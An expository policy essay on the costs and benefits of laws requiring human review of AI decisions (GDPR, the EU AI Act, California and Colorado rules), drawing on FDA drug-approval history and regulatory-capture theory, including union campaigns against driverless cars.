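# The costs of requiring human roles in work that AI could do, and the case against such mandates

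## What a human-role mandate is and what it can cost

A human-role mandate is a legal rule that a person must make, review, approve or be present for a decision or task that an AI system could perform. For example, a law might require a physician to look at every computer-generated refusal of health cover, or allow only nurses to triage patients. Legislators adopt such rules because they expect a person to catch the machine's errors, take responsibility for the result, or keep the public's trust. The rules also take up people's time and can hold back services that software would provide faster or more cheaply. The size of these effects depends a good deal on the rule and on what people would do without it.

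The common name for the arrangement is a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement. The paper also notes that law can encourage firms to keep a person without requiring it, for instance by shielding some decisions from challenge, and can discourage or prohibit a human role. An outright requirement is the clearest case of a mandate, but a strong enough incentive works much like one, as Colorado's new rules show.

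### Four forms of mandate

US legislatures have produced many of these rules since 2025, mostly sector by sector. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) found wording that ranges from "oversight" and "affirmative review" to bans on "solely relying" on AI, and sorted the bills into four groups.

Simple human review is the least demanding kind of mandate. A 2025 Virginia law (HB 1642) bars AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without some human involvement, and a Kentucky law from the same year (SB 4) makes review of public-sector algorithmic decisions depend on the level of risk or the use. Under some weaker bills, companies only have to report whether a person took part. Others don't require disclosure of AI use once anyone has reviewed the document, and Khan worries that even a cursory review can then become an "escape clause".

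Worker-in-command bills give workers control over the AI tools they use, usually through a right to reject, modify or override the output. The Right to Override Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let health workers depart from a clinical decision system's output when their professional judgement favours doing so. California's SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned performance metrics that pressure workers to accept the model's recommendation.

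Bills that require an independent human evaluation go further, because the person must gather evidence apart from the machine's output. Washington's SB 5956, for example, would bar schools from disciplining students based on an algorithmic prediction or score unless a person has investigated independently and considered the context.

Finally, some laws and bills bar AI from a task altogether. An Illinois bill (SB 3702) would bar AI from performing nursing assessments, creating care plans, and making decisions on triage, admission, discharge and transfer. According to Khan, a 2025 Texas law (SB 815) prohibits the use of algorithms in denying health benefits, and Rhode Island allows only people to provide therapy.

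The forms of mandate differ in how much labour they require. A reviewer who glances at a finished file spends a minute on it. One who must collect fresh evidence may repeat most of the work the software was meant to save, and if the law reserves the task for humans, the software saves no labour. The burden of a right to override is harder to estimate. It is close to zero while workers agree with the tool, but otherwise depends on how often they depart from it and how often they are right to.

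### The law as it stood in December 2026

Four laws illustrate these forms, but only Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in full operation. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are wide, and national law may, for instance, permit such decisions if it provides safeguards that include a right to human intervention. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), find it unclear what that intervention achieves, and whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. An EU proposal to revise data and privacy rules was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

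Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration or access to essential services, to let people monitor them, interpret their output, intervene and stop them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

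Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee receives written notice afterwards, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that workers cannot sue and that the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

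Khan placed SB 947 among the bills that require an independent evaluation, and described it as covering hiring and promotion as well. The law as signed is milder and covers only discipline and termination. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final text lets the reviewer corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used to produce it. The reviewer may use personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews but does not have to. An employer could therefore meet the duty with something close to simple review.

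Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, lets machines make decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A person who suffers an adverse outcome may ask for "meaningful human review", which the firm or agency must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, access to the relevant evidence and authority to override the decision, and may not simply default to the system's output.

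All of this applies only where the system's output "materially influences" the decision. The state's attorney general adopted rules on that phrase on 19 November 2026. Under the adopted text, quoted in Staney (2026), *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the state presumes such influence if the tool produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews each candidate, but the presumption still applies because the manager also looks at each candidate's AI score. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. The employer cannot make this rebuttal if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking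 at anything else.

If the tool is covered and a rejected candidate asks for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, which must be done without using AI. A court order in a suit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

Colorado thus mandates review only on request, but it rewards employers who build human judgement into the original decision and keep a record of it, because a successful rebuttal takes the tool outside the law. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, create a similar incentive. They cover a system only when a business uses its output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information,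 and have authority to change the decision.

### Five kinds of cost

One possible cost is worse decisions. A required reviewer can replace a correct output with a mistaken one, and whether reviewers remove more errors than they add is an empirical question whose answer varies with the task. A badly drafted rule can also weaken the incentive to be right. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that Colorado's October draft "penalizes accuracy". The draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. This presumption applied even to a trained reviewer who had reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the test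 is whether the employer saw the output. That wording still lists a decision against the tool among the evidence an employer can offer, and a firm with a good tool and sensible recruiters will have few such decisions to show.

Requiring a human role can also cause delay, so that a decision that is just as good arrives too late. USFN, a mortgage-industry body, says in *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules* that a consumer's dispute brings in a person, which can slow down whatever process is under way. A loan may be delayed by a few weeks, but in medicine a wait can harm a patient's health.

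A human-role mandate can prevent some people from ever receiving a service, rather than just delaying it. Suppose the law requires a professional to spend ten minutes on each case. A professional with six hours a day for this work can clear at most 36 cases, however many the software could prepare. If there are too few professionals, some people get nothing, and this loss doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

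Compliance spending is the most visible of the five. It covers reviewers and their training, notices, legal advice and, in Colorado, records that firms must keep for at least three years. Crenshaw complained in October that the state's Department of Law had provided no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, describes companies that let senior staff go and now hire them as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune still favours oversight, arguing that it should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later, so gross spending may overstate the net cost.

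Finally, a mandate can prevent institutions from reorganising. It requires a person at a particular step in a process, and some of the gain from a new technology may come from removing that step. The American Financial Services Association, a trade body for consumer lenders, gave Colorado an example in a September comment letter (AFSA, 2026). It wrote that in high-volume lending, a documented policy, such as a minimum credit score or a bankruptcy trigger, is often what determines the outcome independently of the model, and no one analyses the case individually. A test based on a human decision-maker's own review suits such a lender poorly. The regulator made some concession on this point. Crenshaw acknowledged that the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal.

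### Separating the mandate from slow adoption

Many organisations are slow to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to any mandate, such as old computer systems, managers who distrust AI, or customers who prefer a person. A mandate is responsible only for the benefit lost because of it. Let *B*₀ be the benefit that AI would yield over some period without the mandate, given how quickly organisations would actually adopt it, and let *B*₁ be the benefit over the same period with the mandate. The forgone benefit is *B*₀ − *B*₁.

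The loss from a mandate should be measured against what organisations would save without it, not against what they would save if everyone adopted the technology at once. Suppose, for illustration, that full adoption would save 100 million hours of work a year, that organisations would save 30 million without the mandate, and that they save 22 million with it. The loss from the mandate is 8 million hours a year. The other 70 million are lost to slow adoption, and repeal would not recover them.

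Article 14, SB 947 and the Colorado act have not taken effect yet, so they can explain little of the slow adoption up to December 2026, except where firms held back because they expected these laws. Article 22 has applied since 2018 and could explain more.

A mandate can also require what firms already do. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018 at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff. A lawyer for Amazon had described a system that generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, but the company maintained that supervisors could override it. If they could, a law that only granted a right to override would have added little cost or protection there. The duty to corroborate in SB 947 would add both, to the extent that supervisors were not already checking the system's decisions.

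### The comparator problem

Estimating *B*₀ requires knowing what would happen without the mandate. The AI system might decide alone. A person might decide alone, because the organisation would not trust an unsupervised tool enough to use it. Or there might be no service, because regulators would allow the software only under supervision and nobody could afford to pay a person to do the whole job.

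In a hypothetical claims office with 1,000 cases, a person working alone gets 100 wrong, the AI system alone gets 60 wrong, and the AI system with a mandated reviewer gets 75 wrong. If the office would otherwise have used the AI system alone, the mandate adds 15 errors. If it would otherwise have had people work without the AI system, the mandate prevents 25. If nobody would have handled the cases, the mandate produces 925 correct decisions and 75 wrong ones, which is a gain only if the wrong ones do not do too much harm. Anyone who quotes only one of these comparisons is assuming what the office would have done without the mandate.

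The mandate's effects need the same scrutiny. The reviewer may work conscientiously, or may approve everything, in which case the office pays wages and waits longer for the same decisions the AI system would have made alone. A Colorado employer might respond by no longer showing scores to recruiters and going back to unaided human judgement. Legislators tend to overlook such responses. Crootof and colleagues call this error the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that algorithms do something badly, add a person to compensate, and forget that the combination has problems of its own.

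Anyone assessing a mandate must also choose what to measure. In their Verfassungsblog essay, Schwemer and Koivisto ask whether the benchmark should be decision quality and error rates or something else, and they warn that unexamined trust in people can entrench flawed practices simply because they are human. But correcting errors is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify for the person in the loop. Others include protecting dignity, justifying a decision and deliberately slowing a process down. If a legislature wants someone who is about to lose a job to have a hearing before a human, counting wrong dismissals measures only part of what the hearing is meant to provide.

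## The case that mandates forgo large benefits

Critics of human-role mandates worry most about people who get a service late or never get it. Gardner and Singer (2026), in *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*, report that 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care providers, and write that people suffer and sometimes die because they cannot get timely, affordable care. Both write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They expect licensed professionals to ask for laws that let patients consult medical AI only under a clinician's oversight. They advise lawmakers to be sceptical, because such laws would preserve the licensing system, which they blame for the shortage.

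In *Healthcare AI Regulation*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, a health-policy think tank, Coleman (2024) similarly argues that patients can be harmed by a faulty AI product but also by delays in bringing a superior one to market. Miller (2024), in *Testimony of Brian J. Miller*, argued from productivity before a committee of the US Congress. Miller is a hospital physician and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, though he spoke in a personal capacity. He cited an estimate that a primary care doctor who followed all the guidelines would need to work 26.7 hours a day, and proposed that AI take over some clinical tasks entirely, such as screening for diabetic eye disease.

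These writers set conditions for removing the human role. Coleman would drop the clinician where data show that the system does not need one. RealClearHealth's *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill* (2026) calls for clearly defined uses, performance above human standards and robust real-world validation. Lobel (2024), a legal scholar, objects that there are hundreds of bills and orders to restrain AI but virtually none to require automation where evidence has shown it to be the safest option.

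The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes much further. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quoted in Fortune (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI which would have prevented deaths is "a form of murder". He objects to anything that slows AI, which would include human-role mandates. By calling it murder, he adds the moral claim that blocking a rescue is as bad as killing. Someone who rejects that claim can still count the deaths against a mandate.

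Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 was one of the earliest mandates for a human role alongside a machine. It required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-powered road vehicle. According to AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), this limited the vehicle to walking speed, and Parliament did not repeal the rule until 1896. The article adds that locomotives were much less likely than horses to escape their driver's control, so the flag guarded against a danger posed mainly by horses.

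### The invisible graveyard

The general form of the argument comes from drug regulation. A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug (a Type I error) or by delaying or rejecting a good one (a Type II error). People injured by a bad drug can be identified, and their families can testify, but when someone dies of heart disease while a good drug awaits approval, the death is recorded as heart disease and nobody traces it to the regulator. Critics call the victims of such delays the "invisible graveyard". Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay, even when it kills more people.

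Some evidence suggests that officials face this incentive. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 case study by the political scientist David Seidman, quotes 1974 testimony to Congress by Alexander Schmidt, commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Schmidt said the agency could not find a single hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent that it had not tried to count them. Seidman notes one likely exception, the drug L-dopa, which the FDA seems to have approved partly because Congress took an interest.

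Several writers now extend the argument to AI. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the FDA's slow handling of COVID tests as a warning. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* applies the phrase to road deaths, but concedes that opponents of driverless cars are not to blame for all of them.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

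Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, blocked its sale because she judged the testing inadequate. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision, and by Seidman's account 1,200 American physicians received more than 2.5 million tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten women who did so in early pregnancy gave birth to deformed babies.

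Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Until then a company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within sixty days. The amendments required a company to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people and to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The manufacturer Parke-Davis, which had filed 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958, filed about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Critics pointed out that the FDA had approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 but only 17 in 1965–70.

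Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been buying useless drugs because of exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug would have dropped as they learned the truth. He compared demand shortly after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the amendments to prevent. As Seidman summarises the results, consumers gained roughly $100 million a year from lower spending on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million from a reduced flow of drugs and information and about $50 million more from weaker competition, leaving a net loss of about $250–350 million a year.

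Peltzman's estimate measures consumer welfare in dollars and does not count deaths, so citing him for a specific death toll goes beyond his findings. He did try to weigh occasional thalidomide-like disasters against delays to major advances, but that part was highly speculative. He thought the safest conclusion was that the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that the country would do better to accept a higher risk of disaster to get new drugs sooner.

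The FDA disputed the study at Senate hearings in 1973, arguing that innovation had begun to decline before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he replied that the FDA's idea of an important drug was highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, made the better objection that doctors prescribe some drugs far too often, so sales are poor evidence of medical value. He also demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans could not get, which was a strange test because the study's estimate depended as much on drugs that nobody had developed.

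The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, examined the medical evidence on most of them, and judged that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. The FDA took this seriously. It had approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972, and in 1974 its head of drugs withdrew the agency's earlier claim that American patients were missing nothing, though he still opposed repealing the amendments. Two of the drugs in dispute were practolol and oxprenolol, heart medicines that some patients tolerated better than the American alternative. Seidman mentions in a note that other side effects of these drugs were discovered after they were introduced in Britain.

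The dispute never produced an agreed figure. An economist on a government review panel thought the available evidence was too weak to judge firmly how the amendments affected consumers overall. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) finds more recent support for Peltzman's side, including unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID vaccines in 2020. Popular accounts often make stronger claims than the research does. *The Invisible Graveyard* (Pandolfi) reports that delay may kill as many as four people for each person that caution saves, and that a three-year lag on beta blockers may have killed about 30,000 Americans, but it does not derive either number.

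### What the argument has to establish

Applied to a human-role mandate, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI system does better than what people would realistically get under the mandate.
2. Organisations would adopt it if the mandate did not exist.
3. The mandate, rather than something else, causes the delay.
4. The lives lost to the delay exceed the lives the mandate saves.

Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, tells an openly fictional story in which all these premises hold. A startup builds a model that spots pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists, a state law requires yearly audits that very few experts can do, and the company moves to Singapore. The law in the story requires audits rather than a human role, but the reasoning is the same. Applying the argument to a real mandate requires separate evidence for each premise.

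Showing that an AI system is better requires trials that measure what happens to people, because a high score on a test set is not enough. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things* reports that many medical AI tools reach clinics without any trial of their impact, and that many don't improve care or cut costs. The comparison must also include whatever people turn to when the law blocks the tool. Mulligan makes this point about drugs, noting that patients often take unregulated and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait. Similarly, Gardner and Singer describe patients today who can't find a doctor and ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. A mandate on specialised medical tools may then leave those patients with a less suitable AI and no clinician, rather than with no help at all.

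Evidence on adoption can only come from places where the law already permits delegation. According to a Cato Institute essay on medical software, the FDA is partly to blame for the slow spread of 3D printing in American hospitals. The number of hospitals with in-house printing rose from three in 2010 to 99 in 2016, still under 2 percent of hospitals. But a hospital also needs equipment, trained staff and enough patients who want custom devices, and the figures don't show how many more would have bought printers under clearer rules.

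Much of the think-tank literature is weakest on causation when used as a case against human-role mandates in particular, because it is mostly about approval before sale. According to the same Cato essay, bringing a complex, high-risk device to market costs tens of millions of dollars, and reviews can last up to a year. Repealing a requirement for a clinician would not remove that expense or delay. The two kinds of rule do overlap, however. The FDA has relaxed enforcement for some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, so a developer can sometimes avoid review by keeping a clinician in the process. To isolate the effect of a mandate, a researcher would have to compare the same tool in places with and without one, much as Wardell compared Britain with the United States, or track waiting times before and after a rule changed.

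Brian Williamson, a consultant who opposes AI-specific safety rules, cites a study in which an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17 percent, and a twelve-week delay raised it by 26 percent. These figures help estimate how many deaths a delay would cause, but they don't show that a mandate caused any delay.

The last premise requires a sum. Suppose the AI system would reach a share *a* of *N* patients a year if there were no mandate, and the mandate keeps it from them for *T* years. Let *r* be their death rate under the mandate and *s* their death rate with the AI system in ordinary operation. Suppose also that the mandate lowers the probability of a large failure by *p*, and that such a failure would kill *D* people. Then

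net lives lost to the mandate = *a* × *N* × *T* × (*r* − *s*) − *p* × *D*.

Suppose an AI system would reach a fifth of the million patients treated each year and lower their death rate from 5 to 4.5 per thousand. A mandate that delays the system by two years would then lead to 200 additional deaths. Suppose also that a large failure would kill 3,000 people. If the mandate makes that failure 5 percentage points less likely, it prevents 150 deaths on average, which is 50 fewer than the delay causes, and the critics are right. If it makes the failure 10 percentage points less likely, it prevents 300, which is 100 more than the delay causes, and the critics are wrong. These numbers are invented, but real disputes are difficult for the same reason, because a trial can measure *r* and *s* while *p* is largely guesswork.

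### Hidden harms and lost trust

A critic of Andreessen's manifesto asked in Fortune (2023) about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end. Those victims can be as hard to see as the victims of delay. Doctors could connect thalidomide to the injury it caused because the injury was rare and striking. If a triage system missed slightly more heart attacks than a nurse would, it would only add a few deaths from a common cause. Seidman saw that a bias towards visible victims can also lead to too little protection, and gave the example of mine safety, where society spends almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on prevention. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the people who monitor autonomous medical AI to a school principal who hears of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

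The benefits of caution are also hard to see. Nobody can name the American children whom Kelsey's refusal spared, and when a reviewer corrects a wrong dose, there is no injury to record. Losses that are hard to see should therefore be measured, because their invisibility alone doesn't show that they are larger than the losses on the other side. As a partial remedy, the Cato essay on medical software, which criticises the FDA, proposes letting developers skip formal review if they disclose how their systems perform and report adverse events. This would reveal some hidden harms, but only those that someone recognised as caused by the software.

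The argument also tends to assume that adoption will follow once the law allows it. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, wrote of an autonomous prescribing pilot in Utah that trust is the foundation of medicine. An early disaster could destroy that trust and lead to much harsher laws. Thalidomide is the obvious precedent, and it is awkward for the critics, because if the 1962 amendments did as much damage as they believe, then one badly tested sedative led to decades of delay for other drugs.

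Suppose a mandate delays a technology by two years, and a disaster would delay it by twenty. The mandate brings forward the expected date of wide use if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. A reviewer who approves everything will not achieve a cut that large. Supervision can also leave the public unprepared. AEI further argues that pedestrians had only ever seen locomotives move at walking pace behind a red flag, so once the flags were gone they failed to get out of the way in time, and many more people were hurt. Its article gives no casualty figures.

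## The case that mandates protect incumbents and freeze institutions

Britain's red-flag rule lasted 31 years. Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to voters, officials and lobbies, offers a general explanation of why costly rules last. Such a rule often benefits a few people a lot while costing many others a little each.

Suppose a law reserves a task for 5,000 professionals, raising each one's income by $10,000 a year and costing each of 10 million customers $8. The professionals gain $50 million and the customers lose $80 million, so the law makes the public poorer on balance. But hardly any customer will attend a hearing to save $8, while many of the professionals will pay dues to an association that sends a representative.

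The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large, scattered groups often fail to organise because everyone in a group benefits from its lobbying whether or not they helped pay for it. As ProMarket (2021) recounts, George Stigler of the University of Chicago concluded from this that compact groups of producers would usually beat unorganised consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry or occupation generally acquires regulation for its own benefit. An established group would rather have a barrier to entry than a subsidy, because newcomers would arrive to share the subsidy. It may also use the law against substitutes for what it sells. Stigler gave the example of building unions, which had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. An AI system that does part of a nurse's or a driver's job is a similar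 substitute for their labour.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks damage weak roads, so Stigler's example mixes private interest with a sound public reason for the limits.

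This idea is now known as regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. Another ProMarket essay objects that Stigler overclaimed. Sam Peltzman, who estimated the cost of the 1962 drug amendments, holds a milder view. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Peltzman's view fits human-role mandates better, because a mandate can protect both patients and professional incomes.

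### Bootleggers and Baptists

A group that wants a law only because it would profit from it will win little public support. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such a group can gain from an alliance with people who support the law on principle. Baptists object to drinking, so they lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, which helps both groups get it passed.

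Yandle reached this view after a job reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but found that its representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of them. He concluded that industry and labour want protection from technological change as well as from competition. Regulators also have reason to prefer a crude, uniform rule, because it leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. A human-role mandate has the same appeal, because an inspector can see at once whether a file is signed but would need weeks to find out whether the decisions in the files were good.

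In disputes over AI, patient groups and civil-liberties organisations are often the Baptists, and the people who now do the work are the obvious bootleggers. But the roles overlap. A nurse who opposes automated triage may worry about both patients and wages, and the theory can apply even if everyone is sincere.

### What licensing did to wages, prices and quality

Occupational licensing reserves tasks for people who hold a government permit. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in a 2013 study that 29 percent of American employees needed a licence, and that licensing was associated with wages about 18 percent higher. Some of that gap may exist because licensed workers are more able to begin with. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies of prices, and with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies of quality.

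The closest parallel to a human-role mandate is a state law that stops nurse practitioners from working without a doctor. A 2016 paper by Kleiner and three colleagues compared states with tighter and looser rules. It found that tighter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, and it found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. When only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less. Infant mortality is a blunt measure of check-up quality, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

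Licensing has also saved lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied the laws that American states and cities passed between 1900 and 1940 to license midwives, and found that they cut deaths among mothers by 6 to 7 percent. Midwives' training varied enormously at the time, and a bad midwife could easily kill a patient. Reserving a task is most likely to do more good than harm where the alternative is that much worse. Under a human-role mandate the alternative is software, so the case for the mandate depends on how good the software is.

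Licensing studies may understate how much a human-role mandate raises prices. They compare one kind of worker with a somewhat cheaper kind, whereas software can handle an additional case at almost no cost.

### Who backs the bills

Many human-role bills do not come directly from organised labour. Khan reports that broad coalitions often support them, including professional associations, civil society organisations and consumer groups. These coalitions resemble the alliance that Yandle described. Unions and professional associations have often backed the bills that let workers override AI tools.

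Some groups that sponsor these mandates have an obvious stake in them. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored a 2024 state law (SB 1120) under which only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. The Teamsters, a union that includes many truck drivers, sponsored a 2023 California bill (AB 316) that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 1120 gives doctors work and authority, but it may also help patients whose insurer's software would otherwise wrongly refuse them treatment.

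In Massachusetts, union opposition kept drivers in their jobs without any new law. In spring 2026 Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, proposed letting companies such as Waymo run ride services without drivers. According to a Boston Globe report of 30 November, recounted in Wilkins (2026), *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, officials had planned to put the provision in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. The governor's office gave way after labour leaders objected, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Labour leaders told Paley at meetings in April and May that the plan could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport, according to Bennett (2026), in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*. The bill went forward without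 the provision, and neither chamber added it.

The drivers had already formed a union that could send a representative to meetings, although seventy thousand people who work alone in their own cars are the kind of scattered group that Olson expected to stay silent. They also only had to persuade the governor's office to leave something out, which is easier than winning the majority in both chambers needed to pass a law.

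Mark Fagan, a transport specialist at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". He also said that policymakers find it hard to choose a direction before they know a technology's total effect on the public, so votes may be only part of the explanation. By October the campaign was also making a public-interest argument, the "Baptist" side of a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that groups testifying before the Transportation Committee warned of safety risks as well as economic ones.

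Similar coalitions have formed elsewhere. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, argues that the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions kept the company out of the city while it was operating in ten other American cities. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, reports that a bill to allow commercial driverless services in Washington, DC, stalled in committee in November amid arguments over jobs and public safety.

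### How a required sign-off fixes the old workflow

A mandate can do more lasting damage than the cost of the wages it protects, because fixing one step of a process limits how fast the whole process can become. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work, and the law requires a person to do two of them. Software that finishes the other eight instantly makes the process five times as fast, and no later improvement in the software can make it faster. In general, if the reserved step takes a share *q* of the original time, the process can never run more than 1/*q* times as fast.

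A human-role mandate discourages firms from redesigning their processes around AI. Without one, an insurer might pay small claims within a minute, check a random sample afterwards, and send only unusual claims to an assessor. If every claim needs a person's signature, the insurer has little reason to build such a system, and software companies will instead sell tools that prepare files for signing.

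*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, shows how much redesign can matter. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran, often on several floors. Many early buyers of electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put the machines on a single floor, arrange them in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power in 1900 and about half by 1920, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

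Owners kept the shafts because their buildings still worked and engineers needed time to learn what the motors could do. No law required it. David's history is therefore evidence of where the gains come from, not of the harm mandates do. It also suggests that a sign-off rule does little harm at first, when most firms would keep the old workflow anyway, and more each year as redesign becomes practical. A legislature that reviewed its rule after two years could easily conclude that it was harmless.

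By the time the rule starts to cause harm, it has defenders. Reviewers have trained for the job, employers have bought software that sends files to them, and professional bodies have written standards for the review. Customers would gain from a faster process, but they have never seen one. Yandle expected full-scale deregulation to be rare because the groups that fought for a rule will fight to keep it.

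The Washington bill shows how drafting can make this worse. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, compares two versions. The original let the city's transport department raise the limit on driverless fleets once it approved an operator's expansion plan. The November version allowed 200 vehicles per operator and 800 citywide, and any increase would have required new legislation, however good the safety record.

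Rules of this kind sometimes give way. Yandle described how microwave and satellite technology undermined AT&T's telephone monopoly, and how rising energy prices helped end airline regulation. Stigler complained in 1971 that the federal airline board had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, ending a freeze that had lasted forty years.

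### Self-interest on both sides

Who supports a rule is poor evidence of whether it works. The midwifery laws would have saved as many mothers even if doctors had lobbied for them purely to get rid of competitors. Capture theory helps predict which rules legislators will pass or fail to repeal, but only evidence on results can show whether a rule is worth keeping.

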